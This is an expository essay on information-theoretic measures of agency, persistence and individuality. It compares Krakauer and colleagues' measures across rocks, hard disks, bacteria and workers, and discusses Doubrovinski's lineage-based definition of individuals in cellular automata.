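A perfectly constant rock scores zero on all three measures because there is no uncertainty about its next state. Goal information is zero for the same reason when the manager sends everyone to room A. If we instead choose a rock at random from 1,024 distinguishable ones, A* is 10 bits, although each rock is just as inert.

The one-terabyte hard disk scores its full 8 trillion bits if we treat every possible set of contents as equally likely. For comparison, consider a simple model of a bacterium. Suppose the sugar around the cell is high or low at each step with equal probability. The cell remembers the last level it sensed. It tumbles to face a new direction if the level has just dropped from high to low, and otherwise swims straight. Its state consists of the remembered level and its current movement.

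| | A* | A, given the environment at the present step | A, given the environment's whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rock | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Full hard disk | 8 trillion bits | 8 trillion bits | 0 bits |
| Model bacterium | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Worker who remembers her assignment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Worker who chose her room by a mental coin toss | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

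The disk's score disappears in the last column because someone outside it wrote the files. The scores of the bacterium and of the worker who got her assignment from the manager disappear there too, so using a longer history doesn't distinguish agents from storage.

A real bacterium holds much more information than this model does. If we count its DNA, and suppose that each of roughly 4.6 million letters could have been different, A* rises to about 9 million bits, which is still about a millionth of the disk's score. Swimming also changes the sugar levels a real bacterium meets, so it isn't clear whether A or A* is the right measure for it.

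The measures can also miss agents, such as the worker who gets a new random order at every step. Her successive states are independent, so A* is zero.

Krakauer and colleagues accept that their formulas don't separate living things from other physical systems. They suggest also requiring robustness, such as homeostatic mechanisms that monitor an organism's internal state and correct deviations. This would exclude the rock and an ordinary disk, but not a computer that repairs its own files.

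### Telling copies apart

Suppose someone makes a perfect backup of the hard disk and keeps it in the same room. If we treat the backup as part of the environment, A for the original drops from 8 trillion bits to zero, because the backup contains everything on the disk. A* is 8 trillion bits whether we count one disk as the system or both, so we can't tell from it that there are two.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) uses copies as the starting point for a new definition. Doubrovinski directed the work, and Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, formulated the definitions and proved the results. The definition replaces mutual information with algorithmic information, which is based on the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Algorithmic information applies to a single object, so it needs no probabilities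 for what else the object might have been. But two perfect copies have identical contents, so no measure of their contents can distinguish them. They can be distinguished because a change to one copy affects that copy's future and need not affect the other's.

The definition applies to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same rule. It looks for lineages. A lineage is a series of regions, one for each time step, that meets two conditions:

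- Each region's contents determine the next region's contents, and the reverse, with at most k extra bits.
- If someone replaces the contents of an earlier region, the later regions carry the change forward. For at least three quarters of all possible replacements, an observer who knows the surroundings can work out the replacement from a later region with at most k extra bits.

Two lineages belong to the same individual at a given time if changes can still pass between them, directly or through other lineages. The first condition lets an individual replace all its material, provided it does so gradually. For example, a ship can keep its identity while a carpenter replaces its planks one at a time. If somebody builds a second ship from the old planks, the original has split into two individuals, and no further fact determines which is the real one. Doubrovinski contrasts this allowance for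 gradual replacement with Krakauer and colleagues' measures, which compare a fixed set of variables from one step to the next.

Doubrovinski proves that a record of what happened isn't enough to identify individuals. Imagine a grid that contains two copies of a pattern, where each cell also has an extra digit, set to zero. Under one rule nothing ever changes, and under another the extra digits move one cell to the right at every step. The two grids look identical for ever, because moving zeros has no visible effect. But if we change the extra digits in the left-hand copy, the change eventually reaches the right-hand copy only under the rule that moves them.

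The definition also has to measure how much of a change reaches later cells, because knowing which cells can affect which isn't enough. In another pair of automata, the same pattern moves across the grid in the same way, and a change to any cell affects the same later cells. But one rule carries every detail of the change forward, while the other reduces it to a single bit per cell, so only the first pattern is a lineage.

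The main example is the parity rule, under which a cell is 1 at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1 now. A single 1 on an empty grid produces four 1s after one step, one on each side of its original position. After another step there are again four, two cells away from the start, because the other contributions cancel in pairs. Similarly, a pattern 100 cells wide and 100 high splits into four separate individuals by step 100, and exact copies of it appear at step 128. Between those steps, the four individuals may look nothing like the original, but each still contains enough information to reconstruct it. The count of four holds for values of k across a range of about 10,000 bits, the amount of information that a square of this size can hold.

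This happens to every pattern, including random noise. Doubrovinski also defines an autonomous region as one whose changes reach a later region in full, while changes just outside it hardly reach that later region. Under the parity rule, whether a region meets this condition depends only on its shape and the elapsed time, so the condition doesn't distinguish the original pattern as an individual from any other region of the same shape.

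Although the definition applies to one actual history, it still relies on a kind of ensemble, because it considers every possible replacement of a region's contents. Doubrovinski proves that, up to small corrections, the condition about carrying changes forward is equivalent to a condition on ordinary mutual information with all replacements equally likely. So hypothetical changes to one rock take the place of a population of rocks. This changes the rock's result from a fail to a pass, because we can scratch a rock in many ways and each scratch will last. A hard disk also passes easily.

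A bacterium is a harder case because almost any random rearrangement of its molecules would kill it, so the test would mostly show what happens to dead material. Doubrovinski notes a similar problem in cellular automata, where random changes to a region containing a membrane almost always open the membrane. A membrane that repaired itself might solve this, but nobody has yet built an example in which the definition provably identifies the enclosed regions. Self-repair also makes the other condition harder to meet, because a system that reverses a change stops carrying it forward.

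### What a goal variable would add

None of these formulas includes a goal. We could add a goal variable G to A* in the same way that Crutchfield and Marzen separated out a fixed parameter:

A* = I(S_{t+1}; S_t | G) + I(S_{t+1}; S_t; G)

The second term is the part of persistence that comes from differences in goals. Suppose the worker remembers her assignment and also has one of two equally likely tunes stuck in her head all day. A* is then 2 bits. The formula attributes one bit to her goal and leaves out the other, which comes from the tune. This improves on A* alone, which doesn't distinguish the tune from the assignment.

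A goal variable also captures the short-lived goals that A* misses. If the worker always obeys orders that change at every step, her location gives 1 bit of information about the current order.

But the formula works equally well for things that aren't goals. If G is the first digit stored on the hard disk, the second term is also 1 bit. We could exclude the disk by requiring G to affect what the system does, but the tilt of the marble's tray meets that condition. To call G a goal, we need a separate reason, such as evidence that the system finds another route when we block the usual one. A goal variable therefore improves the measurement for systems we already have reason to regard as agents, but we can't use it to identify those systems.

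Albantakis's experiment supports treating persistence and agency as separate properties. Albantakis measured how far the agents determined their own internal states and how much their internal units contributed to causing their movements. The second measure did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. One agent from the task without changing symbols scored low on determining its own states, but its internal units contributed a great deal to what it did.

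### Boundaries, time steps and variables

All these scores depend on what we count as part of the system. Suppose the worker can't remember her assignment and reads it from a note on her desk at every step. If the system is only her location and the note belongs to the environment, A is zero and A* is 0.320 bits. If we include the note in the system, both are 1 bit, even though nothing about the worker or the note has changed.

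Krakauer and colleagues show that we can't find the right boundary by trying several and choosing the one with the highest score, because A and A* can only rise or stay the same as the system grows. Counting the hard disk next door as part of the worker would raise her score by 8 trillion bits. Krakauer and colleagues write that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size, but they don't say what the penalty should be.

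In an earlier version of the theory, published under the same title, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) suggest also checking whether nC falls as the system grows. This would help with the disk, because nC falls only if the part we add had been influencing the system. But the same check gives us a reason to include the manager, whose orders influence the worker. Including the manager may be right if we are looking for the organisation that pursues the goal, but not if we are looking for the person.

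The time step matters just as much. A* is lagged information at a lag of one time step. For the original wanderer it is 0.119 bits, but it falls to about 0.00008 bits if we look only at every fifth step. If we film him at 100 frames per step, successive frames share about 0.97 bits, because he has hardly had time to move. The model bacterium's score drops from 0.5 bits to zero if we look at every second step, because it remembers only one step back. The hard disk keeps its full score whether we check it every second or every month. Krakauer and colleagues call the choice of time scale "instrumentally critical", because very short and very long intervals are both unlikely to show the regularities they need.

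Even the rock's A* of zero depends on which variables we choose. If we record whether the rock is warm or cool instead of its shape, and that state stays the same from one hour to the next nine times in ten, A* is 0.531 bits. Accounting for the present weather may not bring A* back to zero, because a rock stores heat from earlier hours.

Once someone fixes the boundary, time step and variables, the scores are facts about the system and the chosen ensemble. But the measures don't determine those choices, and small changes to them affect the scores of the worker and the bacterium more than the disk's. Krakauer and colleagues hope that a search over many possible choices will show which are best supported, but they leave the algorithm to future work.

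Doubrovinski goes further by considering every region at once and using no measure of distance. The definition still needs a list of cells that someone could change independently. Doubrovinski points out that if we could recode each whole state of the grid in any computable way, the grid's history would no longer have parts, and we couldn't tell two copies from one.
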